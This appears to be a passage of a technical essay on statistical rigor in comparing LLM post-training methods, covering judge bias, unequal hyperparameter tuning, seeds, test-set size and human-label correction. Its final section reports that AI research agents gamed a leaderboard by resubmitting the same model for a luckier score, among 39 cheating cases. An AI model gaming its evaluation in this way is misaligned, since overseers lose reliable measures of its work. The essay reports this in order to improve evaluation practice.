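| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

On MT-Bench, a judge that cost 33 times as much as another had only 1.5 to 4 points higher agreement with people. The gap was much larger on JudgeBench, where a judge has to recognize a correct solution. Even there, a higher price didn't guarantee a better judge, since GPT-oss 120B beat both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. An inexpensive judge is therefore easier to justify for AlpacaEval 2's general requests than for Arena-Hard's technical problems.

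If a judge's errors are random, more prompts can make up for them. Suppose the judge reverses the correct verdict on a share e of prompts, regardless of which model wrote the answer. A true gain of Δ then appears as (1 − 2e) × Δ, and detecting it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many prompts. By the MT-Bench figures, GPT-4o-mini would need 1.3 times as many prompts as Claude Opus 4.6 to detect the same gain. By the JudgeBench figures, it would need 6.7 times as many. Its input price is one thirty-third as high, so it would be the better buy in both cases if good prompts were free. (Judges that reason at length also cost more for output, which these prices leave out.)

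A cheaper judge can score more prompts for the same money, but its systematic errors can outweigh the benefit of the larger sample. In AlpacaEval's format, $10 buys 805 verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo or about 4,000 from GPT-4.1, and the extra prompts would lower the paired standard error from 1.45 to 0.65 points. If GPT-4 Turbo had no bias, GPT-4.1 would give the better estimate as long as its bias in measuring the gain was below √(1.45² − 0.65²), or 1.3 points. Even a free judge with unlimited prompts would give a worse estimate than GPT-4 Turbo's 805 verdicts if its bias exceeded 1.45 points.

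Biases of that size are plausible. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard fell from 7.5 points in the original results to 3.8 in the new ones. This 3.7-point drop is well above the 1.3 points that the larger prompt set could offset. However, it is only about two standard errors, and new answers may account for part of it.

Authors who want to use a cheap judge can have an expensive one score both methods on a sample of the prompts and compare the gain under each judge. Close agreement supports using the cheap judge, though both judges may share a bias that only human labels would expose. Arawjo also offers a rule of thumb for studies that use human labels to correct a judge's scores. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation with the human scores is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if that value is below 0.2.

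## Studies that retrain competing methods under equal conditions

Unequal tuning can produce a false gain that adding more test prompts will not reveal. Researchers proposing a method often search its settings thoroughly but take the baseline's settings from earlier work. To check such gains, researchers can retrain all the methods from the same starting model on the same data, tune them equally and give them the same tests.

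### Eight methods with one training procedure

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight preference-optimization methods under equal conditions. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference learning in one stage and have no β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both a separate SFT stage, like the other six, and added a β to their losses. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

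Each method uses the probability the model gives an answer to compute a score r for that answer. Pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) use only the difference between the two answers' scores, as in the DPO loss given earlier.

Pointwise methods (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) also depend on how high or low each score is. ASFT's loss with the added β is

−log σ(β × r_better) − log σ(−β × r_worse)

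Adding the same amount to both scores leaves DPO's loss unchanged but changes ASFT's.

The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. The table shows the range of scores in each group after tuning. Language models judged the first three tests, and the last two rows are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Four pairwise methods | Four pointwise methods |
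|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarization | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 10.6–11.4% | 10.3–10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.8–28.3% | 20.8–23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 28.9–30.2% | 28.4–29.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 31.5–32.8% | 30.8–31.0% |

For summarization, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. Seven methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the comparisons. If seven equally good models were tested on separate prompts, sampling alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The actual standard deviation is 0.7. ASFT scored 87.2%, about two standard errors below DPO if the two scores are treated as independent. Win rates this close to 100% leave little room for good methods to differ.

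The 3B chat models also scored close together, with all eight length-controlled win rates within 1.1 points of each other. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly half a point, so their confidence intervals overlap.

At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. On average, the pairwise methods led by 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.9 points on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral 7B, and every pairwise method again beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

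The difference between the four pairwise methods and the other four was tested with a permutation test. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping had nothing to do with quality, the pairwise methods would take the top four places one time in 70, which gives p = 1/70, or about 0.014. That is the smallest p-value the test can produce, and it would be the same whether the pairwise methods led by half a point or 20 points.

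The result also depends on how one classifies the methods. Cal-DPO's loss contains one pairwise term and two pointwise terms. If it counted as pairwise, the pairwise methods would no longer all outscore the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, because Cal-DPO scored 0.02 points below NCA, a pointwise method.

The same test gave mixed results at 3B. The p-value was 0.014 for the raw win rate and for Arena-Hard, where the pairwise methods led by about 1.5 points, but 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.44 for MT-Bench. The pairwise methods may therefore have an advantage at 3B too, but it is much smaller.

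### One training run per configuration

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe each point in their grid as "a single run", so they trained each chat model configuration with only one seed. The mathematics scores are averages over four seeds, but the untrained base models also have a standard deviation over those seeds, so the seeds changed only the decoding.

Training noise still cannot easily explain the difference between the groups at 8B, because each group average combines four separately trained models. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, and the prompt noise, about 0.8 points per score, does not average out at all within a group. The 5.1-point lead then has a standard error of 1.8 points, which puts it 2.8 standard errors above zero.

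The rankings of individual methods are much less reliable. At 8B, ORPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, 28.3%, but its three best configurations averaged 25.7%. Ranked by that average, ORPO falls from first to last among the pairwise methods, though it stays ahead of every pointwise method.

The comparison doesn't show that the pairwise methods are equally good either. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points at 8B. In the nearest setting tested by Meng and colleagues, it led the best baseline by 3.8 points. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the 0.8-point lead runs from about −2.7 to 4.4 points, which includes the earlier 3.8-point lead. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which checks reported gains from using language models on graph data, warns against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence.

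At least one difference between pairwise methods looks substantial. With Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. But IPO was 1.5 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, so neither method was better on both benchmarks.

### Why pairwise methods might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste part of the model's capacity. For some prompts all the answers score high, and for others they all score low. This overall level doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss trains the model to correct it, which leaves less capacity for learning which answer is better.

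They tested the idea on networks with one to eight hidden units, trained on artificial data with 1,000 seeds per configuration. When the data had no differences in level between prompts, all the losses gave the same accuracy. When levels did differ, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, and the gap closed in networks large enough to learn both the prompt levels and the ranking of responses within each prompt. This would explain why the groups tied on easy summaries but differed on chat at 8B.

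A stronger test keeps the score the same and changes only the form of the loss. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, and ORPO was 7.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also put AlphaPO's score into both kinds of loss. On mathematics, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7B and by 2.4 points at 14B (31.6% against 29.2%). Each 14B model was trained once, so part of that gap could be chance.

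### How equal the tuning was

The grids were less equal than the plan suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published lists of values imply 179 runs instead of the 192 that 24 configurations for each of eight methods would require:

| Method | β values | Learning rates | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| IPO | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| SimPO | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| ORPO | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | 7 | 4 | 28 |
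| NCA | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| ASFT | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The pointwise methods had 112 runs in total and the pairwise methods had 67. If all configurations were equally good and each score had independent noise of 1.4 points, the best of NCA's 36 runs would score about 1.1 points higher on average than the best of SimPO's 7. The pairwise methods therefore performed better even though the imbalance favored the pointwise methods.

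The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tested, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so all five might have improved with a wider range. ASFT came last even though its best rate was inside the range.

### Gains from an under-tuned baseline

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning β. At 8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT, compared with tuning only the learning rate at β = 1. For summarization, the gains were 7 points for ORPO and 43 points for ASFT. Tuning β moved ORPO from about 2 points below DPO at 8B to 1.4 points above it.

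Suppose a new method is as good as ORPO, but researchers tune the new method and leave ORPO at β = 1. They will measure a gain of about 3.5 points. With 805 prompts and a paired standard error of 1.45 points, that gain is 2.4 standard errors. With four times as many prompts it is 4.8, and with 16 times as many it is 9.7. The extra prompts strengthen the evidence that one trained model beats the other, but the methods are still equally good. More training seeds don't help either, because every new ORPO run uses the same poor setting.

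In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, no DPO variant significantly beat DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. It trailed DPO by 11.5 points on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (five seeds, p < 0.0001). SimPO's settings may explain this result. The paper used fixed settings for each variant, which it describes as published defaults. For SimPO, these were β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. To satisfy that margin, the better answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the worse answer's by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. The 8B comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues used a margin-to-β ratio of 0.5, which requires the better answer's tokens to be only 1.6 times as probable.

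The paper argues that tuning would probably not change its conclusions, but the gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained from β make this doubtful. The five seeds show that SimPO does badly with these settings on this model. They don't show that it does badly when tuned. (The settings were not always harmful, since SimPO had the highest score on the same test with a 7-billion-parameter model.)

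Method papers can also favor their own method by copying the baseline's settings from earlier work instead of tuning them. *InCo-DPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, searches four learning rates for the variant but runs standard DPO with the settings recommended by Meng and colleagues. If the four learning rates are equally good and each score has independent noise of 1.4 points, picking the best one inflates the variant's score by about 1.4 points. The copied settings may also suit standard DPO poorly.

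*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly copied hyperparameters can perform. The study trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO on a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations differed by 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 Elo points, and the worst configurations performed worse than the SFT model.

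The best settings changed with the model and the data. Among the nine configurations tested at every size, the one chosen at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine on one preference dataset was the worst on the other. These rankings combine scores from 11 tests, and each configuration was trained with only one seed, so some reversals between close configurations could be noise. But a 295-point range is large enough to hide or create the differences that method papers usually report.

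Even when every method gets an equal hyperparameter search, researchers must choose which benchmarks to tune for. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on the judged chat tests, while 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best on the tests with fixed answers. A baseline tuned on mathematics could therefore be under-tuned for AlpacaEval 2.

### Tuning runs or training seeds

Each training run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 24 to 48 GPU-hours. A full grid of 192 runs for one setting would take about 4,600 to 9,200 GPU-hours, and training every configuration with three seeds would triple that. Their experiments used 651 GPU-days in total, which would cost about $47,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

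*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used all 100 runs in its comparison of DPO variants on repeated seeds and none on tuning. The runs took only 30 GPU-hours because the models were small. Repeated seeds can detect luck in training, which a grid with one run per setting can't, but only the grid can detect a poor choice of settings.

Researchers can get most of both benefits without a larger budget. The table compares three ways to use 24 runs on one method. It assumes that the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and that each run adds independent noise of 1.4 points. This noise level is roughly that of the earlier paired example, including a seed standard deviation of 1 point.

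| Use of 24 runs | True score of the chosen configuration, compared with the average one | Inflation of its reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 configurations, one run each | +3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 8 configurations, three runs each | +2.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 21 configurations, one run each, then three new runs of the best | +3.1 points | None, if scored on new prompts |

Dropping three configurations lowers quality by about 0.1 points, but the three new runs give an unbiased score and a rough estimate of the training noise. For eight methods, both this approach and the full grid take 192 runs.

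A staged search frees up more runs. *Pre-DPO* (2025), another DPO variant, first tries seven values of β for DPO at one learning rate, then tries four other learning rates with the two best values of β. This takes 15 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 35. For SimPO, the same procedure takes 20 runs instead of 60. A staged search can miss a good combination if the best β depends strongly on the learning rate, but the runs saved would be more than enough for repeated runs of both methods.

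Stopping weak runs early is another option. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Training 24 configurations to that point and finishing only the best eight would take about as much compute as 13 full runs. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, where a mistaken early choice also wastes the most compute.

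Authors who lack the resources for either option can still state what their confidence intervals leave out. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that all its tuning comparisons use seed 42, and that its confidence intervals apply to the trained models and do not adjust for configuration selection.

### DPO and reinforcement learning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave the same tuning budget to 17 methods, including DPO and several forms of reinforcement learning. For each method, they tried three values of each of three settings, or 27 combinations, after consulting the method's original authors on which settings to search. The project took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

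But the final win rates come from only 200 prompts. At win rates of about 65% against the SFT model, two methods would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference with 80% power.

| Method | Win rate over SFT, summarization | Win rate over SFT, helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
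| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

DPO beat PPO, long the standard reinforcement-learning method, by 11 and 10 points. Each gap is a little over two unpaired standard errors, before counting variation between training runs. This test cannot distinguish DPO from GRPO or REINFORCE, which are also reinforcement-learning methods, so the results give some evidence against PPO but none against reinforcement learning in general. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing methods, yet it barely beat the SFT model on the second task.

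They also estimate that their judge was right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, the measured gap between methods would be only 40% of the true gap, and detecting it would take about six times as many prompts. Scoring each final model on 2,000 prompts would have added very little to a budget of 3,500 training runs and made the ranking much more informative.

### Reinforcement-learning gains and the starting model's score

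For claims about reasoning, the baseline is often the model before reinforcement learning. Its score depends on the prompt, the length limit, and the program that extracts the final answer. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in seven widely shared papers that claimed reasoning gains with official figures or standardized evaluations, including the one by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported baseline scores that were far too low, and several trained models scored below the properly measured baseline.

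A statistically significant result can still contain this error. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points. That gain is nearly seven standard errors even in an unpaired test. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 28.8 points. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have another source. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and answer extraction could produce much of it without any training.

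Chandak and colleagues compare published scores and do not retrain any models. Some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while the papers may have used none. The researchers concede that the comparison is not fully equal, but argue that a model with better reasoning should still beat a baseline that needs no extra training.

Giving the trained model more attempts than the starting model can also create a false gain. Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticizes papers that compare models on unequal numbers of attempts, and notes that several prominent gains shrink or disappear when the numbers are equal. Researchers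 who re-evaluated safeguards for open-weight models also found that their conclusions were sensitive to details of the evaluation.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* shows how much answer extraction alone can affect scores. It scored the same answers to grade-school problems twice, once requiring an exact format and once accepting a correct number in other formats.

| Model | Exact format required | Other formats accepted |
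|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion parameters, after SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, after DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, after SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT appears to improve the smaller model by 7 points when the exact format is required, but it makes the model 19 points worse when other formats are accepted. The ranking of DPO and SimPO at 7 billion parameters also reverses.

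## Tests of cheaper ways to gain precision

Equal tuning takes extra training runs, which leaves less money for seeds, prompts and judge fees. Some techniques gain more precision from the same budget, and the cheapest use data that researchers already have but rarely publish.

### Publishing the verdict on every prompt

Readers can run a paired comparison only if the authors publish the verdicts on individual prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing increases precision as much as doubling the number of prompts. Miller suggests that papers report the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. These statistics cover only the pairs in the paper, so a later team with a new method would still need the verdicts. The AlpacaEval 2 verdicts for the 40 models in the main table of *SimPO* are 32,200 numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet.

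*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends publishing one plain file with a row for every agent and task. A method paper could do the same, with columns for the model, training seed, prompt, answer, judge and verdict. Later teams could then rescore the answers after a provider retires the judge. Hugging Face supports a shared format called Every Eval Ever, with software that converts existing logs. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking test sets combined, but gives no calculation.

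### Sharing the random draws

Pairing removes noise caused by the prompts, but each model still samples its tokens independently. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a way to let models share the randomness in sampling. To choose the next token, their software adds a random number to each token's log-probability and takes the token with the highest total. Two models that receive the same random numbers and assign similar probabilities will usually choose the same token. Sharing the numbers doesn't change how likely each model is to give any particular answer.

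Suppose a question has one right answer, which model A gives 60% of the time and model B 50%. With separate draws, A alone is right 30% of the time and B alone 20%. With shared draws, A is right whenever B is, and A alone is right 10% of the time. A leads by 10 points either way, but the variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.09, so measuring the lead to the same precision takes less than a fifth as many draws.

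Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Shared draws gave equally accurate estimates with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. For tests like this, Miller recommends the even simpler step of scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which removes decoding noise.

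Shared random draws suit method papers because these papers compare similar models with the same vocabulary. But a chat answer has hundreds of tokens, and once two answers differ in one token, the models are continuing different texts and the shared draws lose much of their effect. The saving on AlpacaEval 2 would therefore probably be much smaller.

Shared draws also change win rates when a judge compares two models' answers directly, because ties become more common. On 500 chat prompts judged by GPT-4o, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit version tied for first place with separate draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared draws. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard avoid this problem because they compare every model with a saved reference answer.

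### Smaller test sets

Early work on cheaper evaluation tried to use fewer questions. HELM, a 2022 collection of 42 test scenarios, cost up to $10,926 per model in API fees. According to Hugging Face, later researchers found that 100 to 200 times less computation gave nearly the same ranking of models. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computation and uses more only on the leading ones. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. It groups questions that earlier models answered similarly and keeps one representative question from each group.

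These results provide little evidence about comparisons between two variants of one method. Most pairs in a ranking of many models have scores that are far apart, and an error of 2 points can easily reverse a gap of 2 points but rarely one of 20. A few reversals between closely scored models barely lower the overall rank correlation.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found, for each subset of a test's questions, the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full test at which the subset ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used the results of several hundred models on four tests with checkable answers, with some models used to select the questions and the rest to test the selection.

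With ten questions, no selection method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The tinyBenchmarks method needed a gap of 12.5 points on MMLU with ten questions. With 500 questions, both tinyBenchmarks and random selection needed a gap of 2 points. Random selection was competitive on the larger tests with about 250 or more questions.

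The results were worse for similar models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the closest 21% of pairs.

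Ranking two models correctly is also easier than showing that their difference is significant. The right order appears 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but detecting the gap with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. A random subset of 500 questions that correctly ranks models 2 points apart 80% of the time would therefore have a minimum detectable gain of nearly 7 points.

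Shrinking AlpacaEval 2's test set would save too little money to justify the lost precision. Cutting it from 805 prompts to a random 100 would save less than $9 per model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. In the earlier paired example, it would raise the minimum detectable gain from 4.1 to 11.5 points, not counting training variation.

Shrinking agent tests would save more because each task is expensive, but it is also harder to do. Hugging Face estimates that they can be shrunk by a factor of 2 to 3.5, citing Ndzomga's study of eight agent benchmarks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish agents. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, shrinking them by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The median saving ranged from about $10 per run on a customer-service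 test to $189 on a web-browsing test.

The rankings from the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the full rankings. Part of this agreement is automatic, since the full score includes those tasks. The filter was much less useful for predicting an agent's actual score. It failed on SciCode, a scientific coding test, where only four of the 65 tasks fell within the range. It also requires full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and the selection becomes outdated as agents improve.

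### Correcting a judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, corrects a judge's bias by combining many of its verdicts with a small number of human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

corrected gain = judge's average gain on all N prompts + average of (human gain − judge's gain) on the n labelled prompts

The second term estimates the judge's bias, so researchers don't need to know what causes the bias. They have to choose the labelled prompts at random and have people assess both models' answers to each one.

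Suppose a judge measures a gain of 5.0 points on 805 prompts. On a random 100 of those prompts, the judge measures a gain of 6.0 points, but humans measure a gain of only 2.0. The judge overstates the gain by 4.0 points on this sample, and subtracting that from the original 5.0 gives a corrected gain of 1.0 point.

A refined version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has less influence. If human and judge verdicts are equally variable, the best weight is ρ, the correlation between them across prompts. The n labels are then worth as much as

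n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. With ρ² = 0.4, the weight is 0.63 and the corrected gain is 2.0 + 0.63 × (5.0 − 6.0), or about 1.4 points. The 100 labels are worth 154, which lowers the standard error from 4.1 points with human labels alone to 3.3.

The 95% interval for the corrected gain runs from −5.1 to 7.9 points. The judge's uncorrected interval, which uses the standard error of 1.45 points from earlier examples, runs from 2.2 to 7.8 points and excludes zero. It is narrower only because it omits uncertainty about the judge's bias.

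Arawjo built this correction into a free software package, *evalstats*, for nine common significance tests. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no true difference, the corrected tests had a false positive rate close to the intended 5%, even when several judge biases acted at once. Tests on the uncorrected scores often exceeded that rate. The correction raised the effective number of labels to about 1.5 times the actual number when ρ² was 0.4, and to about 2.3 times when ρ² was 0.6.

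In Arawjo's demonstration, mentioned earlier, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. The false finding was that their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), when trained raters had found no significant difference (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random choices of labelled essays, and it produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using the human labels alone. The correction's advantage was greater power, as it detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often than human labels alone in simulations with three groups.

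Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and never fewer than 15. Researchers should also develop the judge's instructions on separate data, because a judge adjusted to the labelled prompts will seem less biased than it is. The package does not yet cover win rates as a separate metric, so researchers who report length-controlled win rates would have to develop their own correction.

Thirty labels are far too few to detect the gains in most method papers. If ρ² is 0.4, researchers would need human labels for about 520 of 5,000 prompts judged by GPT-4.1 to match the standard error of 1.45 points. At the price the AlpacaEval maintainers paid crowdworkers, two human comparisons for each of the 520 prompts would cost about $310, and GPT-4.1's verdicts would add $25. With human labels alone, researchers would need 805 prompts, which would cost about $480 to label.

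How many human labels a judge saves depends on how well it agrees with people on the task. For plain wins and losses, Cohen's kappa is roughly equal to ρ. The best judges in *JudgeArena* had a kappa of 0.17 with votes from Chatbot Arena, which makes ρ² about 0.03, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's would give only as much precision as 103 human labels alone. Agreement of 83% with experts on MT-Bench implies a ρ² of about 0.44, but the 83% excludes ties. A judge may also agree less well with people about the difference between two similar models than about either model's answers.

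### Searching first and confirming later

In a staged design, researchers first try many variations with one run each, which gives noisy scores. They then retrain only the few models that matter for the published claim, using new seeds and fresh prompts to get precise scores.

The table splits a budget of about $2,000 at the prices used earlier, with an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 as the judge. One training run costs $32. Scoring a model costs about $3 on 805 prompts and $9 on 3,000.

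| Stage | Work | Training runs | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Ten configurations each of the new method and the baseline | 20 | 805 | $700 |
| Ablations | Eight variations of the new method | 8 | 805 | $280 |
| Confirmation | New method, baseline and one key ablation, six new seeds each | 18 | 3,000 new | $738 |
| Human check | Two comparisons on each labelled prompt | 0 | 500 of the new ones | $300 |
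| Total | | 46 | | $2,018 |

The minimum detectable gain in the confirmation stage is about 2.0 points if the seed standard deviation is 1 point, or 3.5 if it is 2 points. Estimating the seed variation from only six runs raises both figures slightly. If the same money were spent on 57 single runs, the minimum detectable gain between any two of them would be 5.7 or 8.9 points, respectively. Savings on training, for instance from using 4-bit models, could pay for more seeds.

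Ablations in the first stage can detect only large effects, so a key ablation, like that of the β schedules in *LSC-DPO*, belongs in the confirmation stage.

Researchers should preregister the confirmation by publishing a plan that fixes the settings, number of seeds, prompts, judge and main score before they see the results. Without a plan, they could keep adding seeds until the gain becomes significant, which raises the false positive rate above 5%. They could also try a second set of prompts if the first gave a disappointing result.

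The first stage can also be too small to guide the search. Arawjo compared eight wordings of a prompt on a task with known answers. With 20 test items, the highest-scoring wording was not the best 43% of the time. A significance test identified the worst wording in 3% of samples with 20 items and in 97% of samples with 80 items. The 97% figure is somewhat optimistic because Arawjo drew the samples from a pool of only 120 items.

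### Automated researchers and lucky results

AI agents can now run a search like this with little human work, which multiplies the chances of picking a lucky result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models for about 30 minutes per method. A separate program scored each model on three to five benchmarks.

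The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150. The bias can be estimated from the size of the benchmarks, which average about 200 test examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, a method's average score over four benchmarks has a standard error of about 3.5 points on this scale. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points too high, or 6 to 7 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5.

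Inflation of that size matters little for deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap, but it matters more for sycophancy, where two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29%.

Chen and colleagues did hold out one benchmark per problem, which the agents never saw. On all ten of these benchmarks, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one model audits another through conversation. The Petri results were not used in the selection, so they are free of this bias. The chosen method beat the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length. It also worked on larger models, a test that required new training runs.

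Chen and colleagues trained each of 30 ideas from human researchers with three seeds, but each agent submitted one trained model at a time, so a leaderboard score reflects one run. Comparing the best of these scores with the human ideas therefore favors the agents. Retraining a problem's ten leading methods with two more seeds each would take about ten GPU-hours, or $40 at the rate used earlier, compared with about $960 in model fees for five agents working for 48 hours.

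Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and 26 of those 39 involved this kind of resubmission. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its problem. The scoring program could remove the incentive by averaging all scores for a model instead of keeping the highest.

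The study also checked whether the trained models had lost abilities, but noise made this check easier for the agents' methods to pass. A method was rejected only if the trained model's 95% interval on a general test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12.0 points. Both models had answered the same 200 prompts, so Chen and colleagues could have run a paired test without collecting more data. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, each of those five drops would have been significant.
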